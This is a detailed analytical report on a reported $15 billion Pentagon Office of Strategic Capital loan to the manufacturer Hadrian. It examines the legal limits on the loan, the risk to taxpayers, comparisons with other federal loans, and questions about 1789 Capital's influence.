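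The office's program for lending to investment funds gives some idea of how long a review might take. The law firm Mintz (2026) reports that proposals were due on 1 November 2026 and that the OSC expected to issue conditional commitments by 10 March 2027, a little over four months later. A loan to build a dozen factories would probably take longer to review, though officials in a hurry could move faster.

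At closing, the lender and borrower sign the binding agreement, but the borrower may not get all the money at once. Department of Energy (2024) describes further conditions that a borrower must meet before each payment, and the OSC can write similar conditions into its loans. For example, it could lend the money for a factory's machines only after Hadrian had hired the engineers to install them. If Hadrian defaulted after drawing $5 billion and the government recovered 40 percent, it would lose $3 billion. If Hadrian had drawn the full $15 billion, the government would lose $9 billion at the same recovery rate.

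After closing, the OSC monitors the borrower until it repays the loan, which can take up to 50 years. The office can require audits, and a loan agreement would normally let it withhold further loan money if Hadrian missed its targets. But a lender that has already paid out billions may be reluctant to use that power, as in the example of the half-built factories.

### The rule on private money

One provision would be especially hard to meet with a loan of this size. When the OSC lends directly, at least 80 percent of "the total capital provided for the specific technology" must come from non-federal sources at the time of the loan, according to the current text in PolicyRisk's *§149 Office of Strategic Capital*. A direct loan of $15 billion would therefore require at least $60 billion in non-federal capital.

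Hadrian has raised or arranged to borrow roughly $2.4 billion in private money. If no other money counted, the OSC could lend at most about $600 million, and the Navy's $900 million might already exceed the federal share.

The OSC can't be reading the rule that narrowly for every borrower. Under that reading, an $820 million direct loan to Performance Drone Works would need almost $3.3 billion in non-federal capital. The Pentagon's announcement mentions "additional private capital committed alongside" the loan but doesn't give the amount. The office may be counting all private investment in a technology, including money spent years ago. If it defined the technology as automated machining in general, $60 billion might not be hard to find. But Congress wrote "specific technology", and counting a competitor's factories as part of Hadrian's funding gives the word "specific" very little meaning.

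The 80 percent requirement covers only direct loans, so the Pentagon could also avoid it by having the OSC guarantee repayment of $15 billion in bank loans to Hadrian. Taxpayers would still bear most of the risk if the guarantee covered most of that amount.

A change Congress made in December 2025 would make these limits hard to enforce after a loan is signed. Once the director signs a loan agreement, it is "conclusively presumed" to comply with section 149. This assures borrowers and other lenders that a court will not cancel a factory's funding while it is being built. But a court probably also would not undo a signed loan to Hadrian even if the OSC had misread the rule. Someone who thinks the loan is unlawful would have to stop it before closing, and a rival manufacturer might first have to persuade a judge that it had the right to sue.

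### Factories with only military uses

The technology must also be one of 34 kinds that Congress listed, and the official text on GovInfo requires that it is "not a technology that solely has defense applications". The first requirement is easy to meet because "advanced manufacturing" is on the list. The second depends on whether "technology" means Hadrian's manufacturing methods or its products.

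Supporters of the loan would say the technology is Hadrian's way of making things, since the same machines and scheduling software can produce both missile housings and airliner brackets. The law's wording supports this reading. Congress wrote "technology" rather than "product", and "solely" suggests that one real civilian use is enough. The OSC also interpreted the law broadly under President Biden. According to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, its first call for applications covered technologies with "existing or anticipated commercial applications", so a civilian market that didn't exist yet could count.

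Critics can reply that this reading would allow nearly any weapons factory. A plant that makes only artillery shells uses lathes, furnaces and computers, which all have civilian uses. Courts usually try to avoid interpretations that leave part of a law with no effect. The reading also conflicts with the purpose Dewey gives for the dual-use requirement, since a factory full of ordinary machines still depends entirely on the Pentagon if every part it makes goes into a missile.

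Parts for commercial aircraft would qualify under either reading of the law. The loan would be much easier to defend if the proposed factories made enough of them, and ProPublica reported that commercial companies might join as partners. A few civilian orders might satisfy the law's wording, but they would do little to help repay the loan if military orders fell.

Submarine parts are harder to classify. Power stations and merchant ships also need large valves, pumps and castings, so a foundry that makes them could have civilian customers. But a valve made to a Virginia-class drawing and documented to meet the Navy's safety rules has only one customer. The OSC would have a stronger case for a foundry that could sell to both markets than for a line set up to make a single submarine component. "Strategic maritime infrastructure" is also on the list, but a listed technology must still pass the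 dual-use test.

For munitions, the answer probably depends on the type of work. Machining a missile housing is much like machining a satellite part, so the supporters' reading fits that work well. Equipment for filling warheads with explosives, or for testing a complete interceptor, has few civilian uses, so a loan for it would look doubtful even if "technology" means the method of production.

The supporters' reading seems stronger for machining plants, mainly because the wording favors it. It is much weaker for whole munitions factories, and the proposal as reported may include both. The OSC could test each of the twelve factories separately and leave the Pentagon to fund any that fail from its ordinary budget.

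The former official who complained that senior leaders were using the office for deals outside its remit may have meant this requirement, but could equally have meant the size of the loan. The remark, as Raw Story reported it, is too general to tell.

### How much money Congress would have to provide

Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, for the OSC to lend $15 billion, Congress has to appropriate only the credit subsidy, which is the government's estimate of what the loan will cost over its life, in present value. The OSC borrows the rest from the Treasury and repays it as the borrower repays the loan.

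Officials estimate the subsidy from the risk of default, the amount they would recover afterwards, and the interest and fees they expect to collect. Suppose, for illustration, that Hadrian has a 20 percent chance of defaulting on the full $15 billion and that the government would recover 40 percent of it. A default would cost the government $9 billion. A 20 percent chance of that gives an expected loss of $1.8 billion, or 12 percent of the loan, before interest, fees and discounting. This is a weighted average of the two possible outcomes, a loss of $9 billion or no loss at all.

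The result changes a great deal with the assumptions, and nobody outside the Pentagon has the information to choose among them with much confidence:

| Chance of default | Expected loss with 20% recovery | Expected loss with 40% recovery | Expected loss with 70% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.2 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.45 billion |
| 20% | $2.4 billion | $1.8 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 40% | $4.8 billion | $3.6 billion | $1.8 billion |

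Budget records in OpenOMB's *Defense Industrial Base Investment Credit Program* show that about $1.48 billion from the 2025 law was still available at the start of fiscal year 2026. Some $480 million of that comes from the critical minerals fund, which Hadrian probably couldn't use for its factories. The other $1 billion and the $97.8 million for 2026 total about $1.1 billion, or 7.3 percent of a $15 billion loan. That would cover an estimated loss of $900 million, with little left for other borrowers, but not one of $1.8 billion. Less is available if the OSC has since promised some of the money to other borrowers.

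The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes far more for the OSC's lending program, with $20 billion in mandatory funding and $216 million in ordinary appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service. That would be enough to cover even the worst case in the table.

The OSC may not need the extra money, because interest can offset expected losses. By law, it must charge at least what the Treasury pays on debt of similar length, unless the defense secretary finds the project "vital to the national security of the United States". Interest at the Treasury rate would roughly cover the government's cost of borrowing, leaving nothing to cover defaults. But if the OSC charged Hadrian two percentage points above that rate on an average balance of $9 billion over ten years, it would collect an extra $1.8 billion, enough to cancel the expected loss in the main example.

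In practice the extra interest would be worth less than that, because Hadrian would stop paying it after a default and money that arrives in ten years is worth less than money today. A higher rate also makes default more likely, since the factories have to earn more to cover the payments.

Officials seem to expect the OSC's eight existing loans, taken together, to roughly break even or earn a little. In OpenOMB's *Defense Strategic Capital Credit Loan Financing Account*, the budget office lists the loans, which total $4.1 billion, and authority to borrow slightly more than that from the Treasury. If officials expected large losses, appropriated money would cover part of the lending and the borrowing would be smaller. The records also include $38.7 million for "negative subsidy", the budget term for loans on which the government expects to make money.

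Congress appears to have made a similar assumption in 2025, when it provided $1 for every $100 of lending. The OSC can lend the full $100 billion only if the average estimated cost of its loans is 1 percent or less. For a $15 billion loan to Hadrian, 1 percent would be $150 million. If the government charged no extra interest and recovered 40 percent after a default, a 1 percent cost would imply about a 1.7 percent chance of default. That would be very low for a six-year-old company borrowing almost twice its own value.

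The amount Congress has provided will therefore limit a loan to Hadrian only if the official estimate of its cost is realistic. If officials assume that Hadrian will almost certainly pay a high interest rate for many years, even a very risky loan can appear to cost the government nothing. If the loan then does worse than officials expected, the Treasury automatically covers the difference, without a new vote in Congress.

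CSIS's *Government Lending 2.0* explains that the estimate counts expected credit losses but also leaves out strategic gains, such as a more resilient supply chain. Congress could reasonably choose to pay for those gains, but it would need an honest estimate of their cost.

### Who pays after a default

If Hadrian failed, its shareholders, including 1789 Capital, would lose first, and they would probably get nothing until the lenders had recovered what they could. But shareholders can lose only what they invested, and private investors have put in roughly $2 billion. Even if none of that money had been spent, it could not cover most of a $9 billion loss. Taxpayers would bear the rest unless the loan agreement made someone else responsible.

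Collateral reduces the loss only if someone will buy it. Standard cutting machines should be fairly easy to sell, but a specialized press or a foundry in a small town could be much harder. Hadrian's factories also rely on the company's own software, Opus. If the borrower were a subsidiary that owned only the buildings and machines, the government might seize twelve factories without gaining the right to use the software that runs them. The OSC should require either rights to the software or a guarantee from Hadrian itself.

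Seniority determines which lender is repaid first. Suppose the government lent $15 billion and banks lent $5 billion, and the factories sold for $8 billion after a default. If the government ranked first, it would collect the whole $8 billion and lose $7 billion. If the two ranked equally, the government would get three-quarters of the money, or $6 billion, and lose $9 billion. If the banks ranked first, they would recover their full $5 billion, and the government would get the remaining $3 billion and lose $12 billion.

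Congress generally prohibits the OSC from letting its loan rank behind other investors' claims in a bankruptcy. The director can waive the rule to reduce the risk to repayment. A waiver could make sense if a bank would lend the last $500 million needed to finish a factory only with the right to be repaid first. Since December 2025, the OSC has also been able to use any priority the federal government has in collecting debts, though the main federal priority law doesn't apply in formal bankruptcy cases.

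A stock warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, so it becomes valuable if the company does well and is usually worthless if it fails. Warrants could let taxpayers share the gains if Hadrian succeeded, and those gains could make up for losses on other loans. They would not reduce the government's loss if Hadrian defaulted.

In the example with an expected loss of $1.8 billion, Hadrian repays in 80 percent of cases, so the warrants would have to earn $2.25 billion in each of those cases for the government to break even on average. Even under the generous assumption that Hadrian's value always tripled from the August level when it repaid, the government would need warrants to buy about 14 percent of the company at the August price, which would be a large stake.

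Because the OSC's power to take shares is disputed, it is also doubtful whether the office may ask for warrants, which are rights to buy shares. The Congressional Research Service reports that a House version of the 2026 defense bill would have granted the power to take shares, but in May 2026 Congress was still considering the question. Pentagon lawyers might argue that the dispute doesn't cover warrants because they aren't shares until someone uses them. Critics could answer that a right to buy shares is worth little to an office that isn't allowed to own them.

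A consortium could protect taxpayers better than warrants, depending on who signs the loan. The law allows the OSC to lend to a joint venture or a "strategic alliance" of companies, so Hadrian's reported description of the borrower presents no legal problem. Suppose four companies, including Hadrian, are building the twelve factories, and Hadrian fails while the other three stay healthy. With a 40 percent recovery on whatever goes unpaid, the government's loss could vary widely:

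- If each company borrowed $3.75 billion separately, the government would lose $2.25 billion on Hadrian's share, and the others would go on repaying theirs.
- If all four promised to repay the entire loan, the other three would have to cover Hadrian's share. The government might lose nothing, though companies with strong finances might refuse to sign such a promise.
- If Hadrian borrowed everything and paid the others as suppliers, the government could lose $9 billion.
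- If the four set up a new company to borrow the money, its factories might survive Hadrian's failure. But if the new company itself failed, its owners could walk away unless they had guaranteed the loan, and the government could again lose $9 billion.

A consortium might also make the 80 percent rule easier to meet, because money the partners put into the same factories would count as non-federal capital. Even then, four companies would each have to put in $15 billion for a $15 billion direct loan to meet the rule.

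## How the sum compares with other government loans

A $15 billion loan would be ten times the largest deal the Office of Strategic Capital (OSC) has announced under the current administration, but less unusual for the federal government as a whole. In 2026 the Energy Department backed a larger sum for one power company, and the government put far more into the insurer AIG and into General Motors during the 2008–2009 financial crisis.

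### The office's other deals

The status column gives the position when each deal became public, and some of these loans may have closed since.

| Borrower | Product | Amount | Announced | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfspeed | Silicon carbide wafers and power devices | $1.5 billion | October 2026 | Conditional |
| Sila | Battery materials and cells | up to $1.4 billion | August 2026 | Conditional |
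| Performance Drone Works | Drone components | up to $820 million | by August 2026 | Conditional |
| Energy Fuels | Rare earths | $725 million | June 2026 | Conditional |
| Vulcan Elements | Rare earth magnets | $620 million | November 2025 | Conditional |
| Phoenix Tailings | Rare earth processing | $500 million | June 2026 | Conditional |
| Neros | Drones | $450 million | by November 2026 | Conditional |
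| Sunrise Energy Metals | Scandium | $400 million | August 2026 | Commitment |
| 6K | Battery cathode material | $250 million | November 2026 | Conditional |
| LeoLabs | Radars that track objects in space | $150 million | November 2026 | Conditional |
| Stoke Space | Rocket launchpad | $150 million | October 2026 | Conditional |
| PsiQuantum | Quantum computers | $150 million | October 2026 | Conditional |
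| Niron Magnetics | Magnets without rare earths | $150 million | August 2026 | Commitment |
| MP Materials | Rare earths | $150 million | 2025 | Reported as lent |
| ReElement | Rare earth processing | $80 million | November 2025 | Conditional |

These fifteen deals total about $7.5 billion, half the reported sum for Hadrian, and their median is $400 million. Dewey's list and the budget office's records each total only about $4 billion because they cover fewer deals.

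News reports often describe a loan commitment as if the borrower already had the money. Northey (2025) wrote in *‘Never met Donald Trump Jr.’* that Vulcan had "secured" a direct federal loan, but the Pentagon's announcement, *Department of War's Office of Strategic Capital Agrees to Joint $700M Conditional Loan Commitment*, describes only a conditional commitment.

The office's deals have grown quickly. Vulcan's $620 million was reportedly its largest at the end of 2025, according to Senator Warren's letter. Energy Fuels passed that in June 2026, according to the news aggregator Particle News, and Performance Drone Works had passed Energy Fuels by early August (Bennet, 2026, *Office of Strategic Capital Commits Up to $820M Loan*). Days later, the office committed up to $1.4 billion to Sila (Reuters, 2026). The largest deal grew to about 2.4 times its previous size in eleven months, from Vulcan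 to Wolfspeed. A $15 billion loan would be ten times the size of Wolfspeed's.

Wolfspeed makes wafers and power devices from silicon carbide, a semiconductor that handles high voltages and heat better than ordinary silicon. The devices have military and commercial uses, and the OSC's loan would be combined with private capital, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital Pledges $1.5 Billion Conditional Loan to Wolfspeed* (2026). Wolfspeed is decades older than Hadrian and has large factories, but it had come out of bankruptcy only about a year before the commitment, so the OSC is evidently willing to consider risky borrowers.

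The Pentagon defended the size under discussion by pointing to other multibillion-dollar deals, but none of those had become public by early December 2026. OSC director David Lorch has given a range of $1 billion to $5 billion for the office's deals, yet only two of the fifteen reach $1 billion. Either the office has been making smaller deals than he intended, or it has not yet announced the larger ones. The Pentagon may also have meant share purchases, since Kimmins reports only that it spoke of "deals".

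If the real figure for Hadrian were $5 billion, it would be more than three times Wolfspeed's but within the range Lorch has described. A $15 billion loan would be ordinary only if the unannounced deals were much larger than any he has described.

### The loan and the size of the borrower

The reported loan is about 1.9 times Hadrian's August valuation. The OSC has made at least one loan that was larger relative to the borrower's valuation, its $620 million loan to Vulcan. According to Common Dreams, Vulcan was worth an estimated $200 million around the time 1789 Capital invested and an estimated $2 billion three months later. The loan was about three times the first estimate and less than a third of the second.

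The first ratio is the fairer comparison because, like Hadrian's, it uses a valuation from before the loan became public. A large government loan can lead investors to value a company more highly, so a low ratio of loan to valuation calculated afterwards is poor evidence that the borrower was strong enough to take on the debt.

Hadrian's loan would also be larger than Sila's relative to recent private investment. It would be eleven times Hadrian's August funding round, while Sila's loan could be nearly five times the $300 million that, Reuters reported, Sila had raised from investors the month before its loan commitment.

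Some of the smaller deals have much more private money behind them relative to their size. LeoLabs' $150 million loan comes with an equal amount of private investment (Newsroom America, *Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital Signs $150 Million Conditional Loan With LeoLabs*, 2026). The OSC expects its $250 million loan to 6K to bring in an equal amount of private capital (Newsroom America, *Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital Signs $250 Million Conditional Loan With 6K*, 2026). On the same terms, Hadrian would need $15 billion of private money, about six times what it has raised or arranged to borrow so far.

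LeoLabs' private investors are providing only half of the new money, which is further evidence that the OSC doesn't read the lending law's 80 percent rule narrowly.

### Among the largest government loans

ProPublica reported that the loan "would rank among the largest government loans in U.S. history." Its ranking depends partly on which kinds of government support count as loans.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Form |
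|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 2008 | up to $85 billion at first | Emergency credit from the Federal Reserve |
| General Motors | 2008–09 | about $50 billion | Loans, most of which became shares |
| Georgia Power and Alabama Power | 2026 | $26.5 billion | Loan guarantees, closed |
| Up to five nuclear power projects | 2026 | $17.5 billion | Loans, conditional |
| Hadrian, or a consortium | – | up to $15 billion | Loan, under discussion |
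| BlueOvalSK (Ford and SK On) | 2023 | $9.2 billion | Loan, amount first approved |
| Rivian | by January 2025 | $6 billion | Loan |
| Alliant Energy | 2026 | $5.1 billion | Loan package, closed |

The two power companies at the top of the Energy Department's list, Georgia Power and Alabama Power, both belong to Southern Company. The department's *The Energy Department is Lowering Electricity Costs in Georgia and Alabama* calls their deal a loan package. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) describes it as guarantees of $22.4 billion for Georgia Power and $4.1 billion for Alabama Power. The distinction often matters little to taxpayers, because many Energy Department guarantees cover loans from the Federal Financing Bank, which is part of the Treasury. In those cases the government both supplies the money and bears the risk.

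The nuclear package is larger in total than Hadrian's loan, but its individual loans would average $3.5 billion. The package would consist of up to five loans, each for the parts of two reactors that take longest to make, according to Department of Energy (2026).

If Hadrian's reported description of a consortium is right, and each member borrowed its own share, the $15 billion might be split in the same way, and no single loan would be close to a record. If Hadrian borrowed the whole sum itself, Georgia Power's would be the only larger single-borrower Energy Department deal in the table. ProPublica's "among the largest" is accurate on the reported terms but could be wrong on other terms.

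The rescues are a poor comparison, though, because the government lent to AIG and General Motors out of fear that their collapse would hurt everyone else, while the Hadrian loan would pay for growth. The largest factory loan in the table is the $9.2 billion for BlueOvalSK, a battery venture. Trellis described it as the Energy Department loan office's biggest single loan at the time. At the full $15 billion, Hadrian's loan would be about 1.6 times as large, and BlueOvalSK had two large manufacturers as its parent companies.

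### How earlier borrowers did

Critics of federal lending mention the failure of Solyndra, a young solar panel maker in California, more than any other. The Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan for the company in 2009. Solyndra drew nearly all of it and went bankrupt in 2011. Tesla borrowed $465 million from the department in 2010 and repaid it in 2013, nine years early.

Tesla's success did very little to make up for Solyndra's failure. Tesla repaid its loan with a few years' interest, and its shareholders kept the enormous gains that followed. A lender that earns only interest needs many loans to be repaid to cover the loss from each one that fails.

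The Department of Energy's overall lending record looks much better than its record with Solyndra. As of 30 June 2026, borrowers had drawn $52.8 billion, and the department put actual and estimated losses at $1.03 billion, or 2.0 percent of the money paid out. Solyndra accounts for roughly half of those losses.

The 2 percent figure is a little low, because borrowers have repaid only $17.8 billion of principal. Most of the rest is still outstanding, and some of it may never be repaid. Dividing the losses by the sum of losses and repayments gives about 5.5 percent. That rate is somewhat too high, because the department's loss figure already includes estimated losses on loans that borrowers are still repaying.

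The recent fall in the loss rate also means little. The Department of Energy's *LPO Portfolio Performance Summary* gave a rate of 2.1 percent in September 2025, with losses still at $1.03 billion. The rate fell only because the department had paid out another $3.8 billion.

The department also reports a gain of $5.87 billion for the federal budget, the interest it has collected minus its losses. But this leaves out what the Treasury paid to borrow the money, so it isn't a profit in the ordinary sense. *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts Cost the Government?* (2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, argues that governments generally underreport the costs and risks of their lending.

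By June 2026, borrowers had drawn about 42 percent of the $126.3 billion in loans and guarantees the department had issued. Another $36.2 billion was in conditional commitments, which are easier to abandon. In its first year, the Trump administration restructured, revised or eliminated more than $83 billion of loans and commitments from the Biden years, according to Power Magazine. The proposed Hadrian loan could likewise come to nothing under a later administration, or end up funding only a few factories.

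### Why the 2 percent doesn't carry over

Many of the Energy Department's biggest loans went to companies that were very likely to survive. Southern serves 9 million customers and plans to spend $81 billion over five years, Utility Dive reports, so the $26.5 billion is about a third of its planned spending. Regulators normally let a utility charge its customers for approved costs, so it has a dependable way to repay. The Daily Signal's *$15.7 Billion Company Receives $259 Million Loan (of Your Money)*, a critical article, says the two largest loans in the department's program for carmakers went to Ford and Nissan. It also lists Solyndra and the electric carmaker Fisker as failures.

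The department's average therefore combines very large loans to established companies with much smaller ones to startups. Hadrian is a young company, but its loan would be as large as those to the established companies. The nearest match is Rivian, a fairly young manufacturer that borrowed billions to build a factory. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) puts its loan at $6 billion. But Rivian was already selling tens of thousands of vehicles a year, and its loan is too recent to show whether such lending works.

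One default could also matter much more than the average. If Hadrian defaulted on the full $15 billion, the government would lose $9 billion even if it recovered 40 percent. That is nearly nine times the Energy Department program's total losses, and more than the OSC has committed to all fifteen companies in the first table. The closest precedent for a loss of that size on one manufacturer is General Motors, on which the government lost more than $10 billion.

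These comparisons don't show how likely Hadrian would be to default. Solyndra and Tesla each borrowed about a thirtieth as much, and they sold solar panels and cars to customers who could go elsewhere. Hadrian would sell largely to a military that is short of what Hadrian makes, which should make its revenue safer than theirs, as long as its factories work.

The nuclear loans may be more useful as a model for the terms than as a measure of the risk. Westinghouse and its partner in each project must invest $1 billion of their own before they can draw on an average of $3.5 billion in federal money, and the purchases are staggered. At the same ratio, Hadrian and any partners would have to invest about $4.3 billion before drawing on a $15 billion loan. That is three times what Hadrian raised in August, so the government would quickly learn whether established manufacturers were willing to risk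 their own money on the factories.

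## Whether 1789 Capital's stake influenced the government

If the Pentagon lent Hadrian $15 billion, the company's shareholders, including Donald Trump Jr.'s firm, 1789 Capital, could profit long before anyone knew whether the factories worked. No public evidence shows that Trump Jr., the firm or the White House intervened to help Hadrian get the loan or its earlier contracts. Critics mainly cite the timing of 1789's investment, which came before Hadrian won nearly $1 billion in military contracts.

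### 1789 Capital and what its partners earn

Omeed Malik, a banker, launched 1789 as an "anti woke" investment firm, and it had $150 million to invest when Trump Jr. joined, according to Fortune (2024). Fortune said the small sum could make it hard for 1789 to compete with larger firms, but that Trump Jr. could attract companies and help with fundraising. By September 2026 the firm managed more than $3 billion, according to Axios' *1789 Capital fires back at Congressional inquiry* (2026). Four months earlier, Axios' *Trumpworld's presidential gold rush* (2026) had reported growth from $200 million to $3.5 billion. By any of these figures, 1789 has grown at least 15-fold.

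Venture firms mostly invest other people's money. The partners usually earn a yearly fee of about 2 percent of the money they manage, plus about 20 percent of any profit, a share known as carried interest. 1789's terms aren't public, but at the usual rates its fees would have grown from $3 million a year to $60 million, whether or not its investments did well. If the firm bought Hadrian shares for $50 million and later sold them for $200 million, the partners would also receive $30 million of the $150 million profit.

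Trump Jr. shares in the profits but doesn't sit on the committee that chooses investments, according to *Lawmakers call for Pentagon probe of Trump family-backed companies* (2026), a Washington Post article that appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer. He could still bring deals to that committee, because his role includes "new investment origination, capital raising and strategy". The Democratic congressman Jamie Raskin (2026) quoted that description from the firm's website in a letter to 1789.

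Raskin also cites a New York Times report that 1789's main fund had returned roughly 200 percent by June 2026, ten times the average for similar firms founded in 2023. That return would have tripled $150 million to $450 million. The other $2.5 billion or so must be money that clients invested after Trump Jr. arrived, plus gains on that money. His name may have made the partners much richer through fundraising, without any favor from the government.

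### Hadrian's funding rounds and contracts

- Before the November 2024 election, Hadrian's chief executive, Chris Power, gave tens of thousands of dollars to political organizations aligned with Trump, according to NPR's *Democrats probe whether Trump Jr.-aligned businesses benefit from government access* (2026).
- In July 2025, 1789 invested in Hadrian for the first time, NPR reports. Hadrian announced its $260 million Series C the same month, led by two existing investors, Founders Fund and Lux Capital.
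- In January 2026, accounts advised by T. Rowe Price led a round that valued Hadrian at $1.6 billion. 1789 took part again, according to Cooley's *Hadrian Partners With T. Rowe Price to Accelerate the Reindustrialization of America* (2026), an announcement by Hadrian's law firm.
- In March 2026, the Navy and Army awarded Hadrian the nearly $1 billion in contracts. Raskin calls these the company's first federal contracts, as Swenson (2026), in *House Democrat expands investigation into Donald Trump Jr.'s investment firm*, reported for the Associated Press.
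- In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that Hadrian was discussing a new round at a valuation of $7.5 billion, according to The Next Web's *A defence startup that builds AI factories just raised $1.37bn* (2026).
- On 6 August 2026, Hadrian announced the Series D, which raised $1.37 billion at a valuation of $7.87 billion. WSGR, the law firm that advised on the sale, names the lead investors as WCM Investment Management, Washington Harbour Partners, Valor Equity Partners, 137 Ventures, Baillie Gifford and JPMorgan Chase. It also lists "major participation by 1789 Capital".
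- On 24 November 2026, ProPublica reported the loan talks.

1789 has put money into Hadrian at least three times, but it led none of these rounds. The size of its minority stake is undisclosed, and the phrase "major participation" doesn't narrow it down much. If 1789 had supplied a tenth of the money Hadrian raised in August, for example, it would have bought about 1.7 percent of the company, on top of whatever it already owned.

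Power's donations came before 1789 invested. They are legal, and NPR points out that political donations aren't necessarily evidence of wrongdoing. But they could have earned Hadrian political goodwill of its own, so even proof that officials favored the company wouldn't show that they did it for 1789.

The most useful missing date is the one on which Hadrian first proposed the loan. The Pentagon's documents reportedly mention the August share sale, but the loan talks could have started before it. If so, the buyers may have known that billions in federal money might follow, and may have paid more for the shares for that reason.

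### How a loan could raise the value of existing shares

Suppose investors value Hadrian's shares at $8 billion without a loan. With the loan, they see a 60 percent chance that the factories succeed and the shares are worth $20 billion after allowing for the debt, and a 40 percent chance that the factories fail and the shares become worthless. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes average $12 billion, so the shares would rise by half when the government signed the loan, before Hadrian had built anything.

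A 2 percent stake in Hadrian would rise in value from $160 million to $240 million. If a venture firm sold its stake at that point, its partners' usual share of the extra profit would be $16 million, which they could keep even if the factories later failed.

The government would take the same gamble on much worse terms. With a 40 percent chance of failure and 40 percent of the loan recovered after a failure, its expected loss on the full $15 billion would be $3.6 billion before interest. Shareholders as a group would have gained $4 billion, much of it in this example because taxpayers took on risk. A low interest rate would increase the shareholders' gain, because the money Hadrian saved on interest would belong to them.

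An increase like this exists only on paper until the investor sells its shares. Power doesn't plan to list Hadrian on a stock exchange before 2029, according to The Next Web, although shareholders in private companies can sometimes sell to one another. A venture firm can also use a paper gain to attract new clients, whose money brings in more fees.

Excluding the new money, Hadrian's August valuation was about $6.5 billion, roughly four times its January valuation. A $10 million stake bought in January would have been worth about $40 million by August, if Hadrian issued few other shares in between. T. Rowe Price's clients got the same increase as 1789. The whole industry was also booming, and The Next Web reports that defense startups raised a record $35 billion or so from private investors in the first half of 2026.

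### What each party denies

Trump Jr. answered the general accusations at an Axios event on 17 November 2026, a week before the loan talks became public. *Trump Jr. denies corruption allegations against venture capital firm* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he rejected the idea that he should "sit in a corner, suck my thumb" until his family left politics. According to NPR, he said that the timing of his move to 1789 was a coincidence, since he had worked with Malik for years, and that he probably hadn't spoken to his father in three weeks. He added that if he were doing what critics allege, it would become public almost at once.

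The Vulcan loan is a reason to doubt that last point. The Pentagon announced it in November 2025, and ProPublica revealed the White House's request for it only in late May 2026. Trump Jr. denies any part in that request, but the case shows that an intervention can stay hidden for more than six months.

Kimmins reports that Trump Jr.'s lawyer, Alan Garten, said his client had no role in Hadrian being considered for any contract and no involvement in the company's operations. It is unclear whether "any contract" includes a loan. A loan agreement is a contract in the ordinary sense, but people in the defense business often use the word only for purchases.

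1789 said that it doesn't get involved in government contracts sought by the companies it invests in. After the Vulcan loan, the firm also said it hadn't known about the deal before it was public, according to ProPublica. Its statement about Hadrian, as Kimmins reports it, doesn't include that denial. The omission isn't very suspicious, because a company would normally tell a large shareholder about plans to borrow twice its own value. 1789 could have learned about the loan from Hadrian without helping Hadrian get it.

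ProPublica asked the Pentagon whether the White House, Trump Jr. or 1789 had lobbied for the loan. The Pentagon replied that no company gets preferential treatment and that connections play no role. This doesn't answer the question, because someone could have lobbied without success. The Pentagon also used nearly the same words about Vulcan, where the White House had asked for the deal, so the statement is little evidence of what happened in either case.

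### Testing the argument from timing

Raskin argues that 1789 has developed an "uncanny ability" to find companies just before the administration helps them. Inside help would produce this pattern, but so could luck or good judgment. Choosing among these explanations depends on what else would be expected if each were true.

A firm with many investments will by chance own some companies that win government backing, and critics naturally talk about those. If luck explained 1789's winners, the firm would also own plenty of companies that won nothing. Working out its success rate requires a full list of its investments, which Raskin has asked 1789 to provide.

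The best available count, by the Washington Post, covers 15 companies in which either of the president's older sons had an interest. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD IG re Corruption in Pentagon Awards Process* (2026) says these companies received $3.2 billion in awards after the Trump-linked firms became involved, plus $3.1 billion in options for future contracts. But SpaceX and Anduril account for 97 percent of the direct funding, according to a summary of the Post's analysis in Il Foglio's *The defence makes the Trumps rich* (2026), and both were already major contractors.

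Il Foglio reports that ten of the 15 companies had done business with the government before the brothers invested, and that five won their first contracts afterwards. Hadrian resembles those five if Raskin is right about its contracts. The analysis includes only companies that won federal business, so it can't show how many of the brothers' other investments won none.

If 1789 were relying on good judgment instead, it would tend to buy shares alongside experienced investors, in companies whose prospects anyone could see from public information. Hadrian fits that pattern well. In July 2025, the month of 1789's first investment, Congress passed the law that provided the Navy's $900 million and greatly expanded the Office of Strategic Capital's (OSC's) lending. An investor who read the law could see that manufacturers of submarine parts and munitions were likely to do well. Hadrian also already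 supplied large defense companies, and well-known firms with no obvious need for Trump Jr.'s help led every funding round.

1789 Capital may have had an advantage in judging what the administration wanted. According to Responsible Statecraft, Trump Jr. told an investment conference that his firm understood the administration's aims because it had "helped craft some of the messaging". Knowing that the White House wants more American factories is much less valuable than knowing which company will get a contract, but a person who talks regularly with officials could easily learn both.

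If 1789 Capital had advance knowledge of specific decisions, we would expect it to have invested unusually large sums shortly before favorable ones and avoided companies facing unfavorable ones. The January 2026 round came about ten weeks before the Navy and Army contracts, but a $900 million Navy deal takes time to negotiate, and Hadrian could have told all its January investors that one was likely. T. Rowe Price's clients bought at the same time. The timing would be much more suspicious if 1789 had bought far more than usual in that round, or if its files showed that officials had told it things that Hadrian hadn't.

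Raskin also quotes the president as telling CNBC in July 2026 that his eldest sons have "inside information" with "almost anything they do". The remark is too vague to show what, if anything, Trump Jr. knew about Hadrian.

One of Raskin's other examples fits his theory less well. The administration moved a $22 billion headset contract from Microsoft to Anduril early in 2025, and reports that 1789 was buying a stake in Anduril came later. 1789 may have bought its shares before the reports appeared. If it didn't, it invested after Anduril had already won the headset contract, and Anduril's later contracts would be weaker evidence of 1789's foresight.

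Direct intervention should leave evidence inside the government, such as a message from the White House, an instruction to hurry, or a decision to move Hadrian ahead of other applicants. Senior officials might also have dismissed the staff's doubts without answering them. The White House says Hadrian brought the idea to the Pentagon. The loan's size could reflect favoritism, but it could also reflect an ambitious company asking for far more than it expects to get.

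The lack of such traces is only weak evidence that nobody intervened, because the loan talks became public less than two weeks ago and most of the relevant records are not public.

Officials might also favor Hadrian without being asked, to protect their careers. An expert quoted in the senators' letter thinks they could reasonably see acting against the Trump family's financial interests as "a dangerous thing". In that case, Hadrian could be getting special treatment even if Trump Jr., his lawyer and 1789 were all telling the truth, and investigators might find no trace of it in anyone's messages. The only way to detect it would be to compare how the government treats companies with and without connections to the family.

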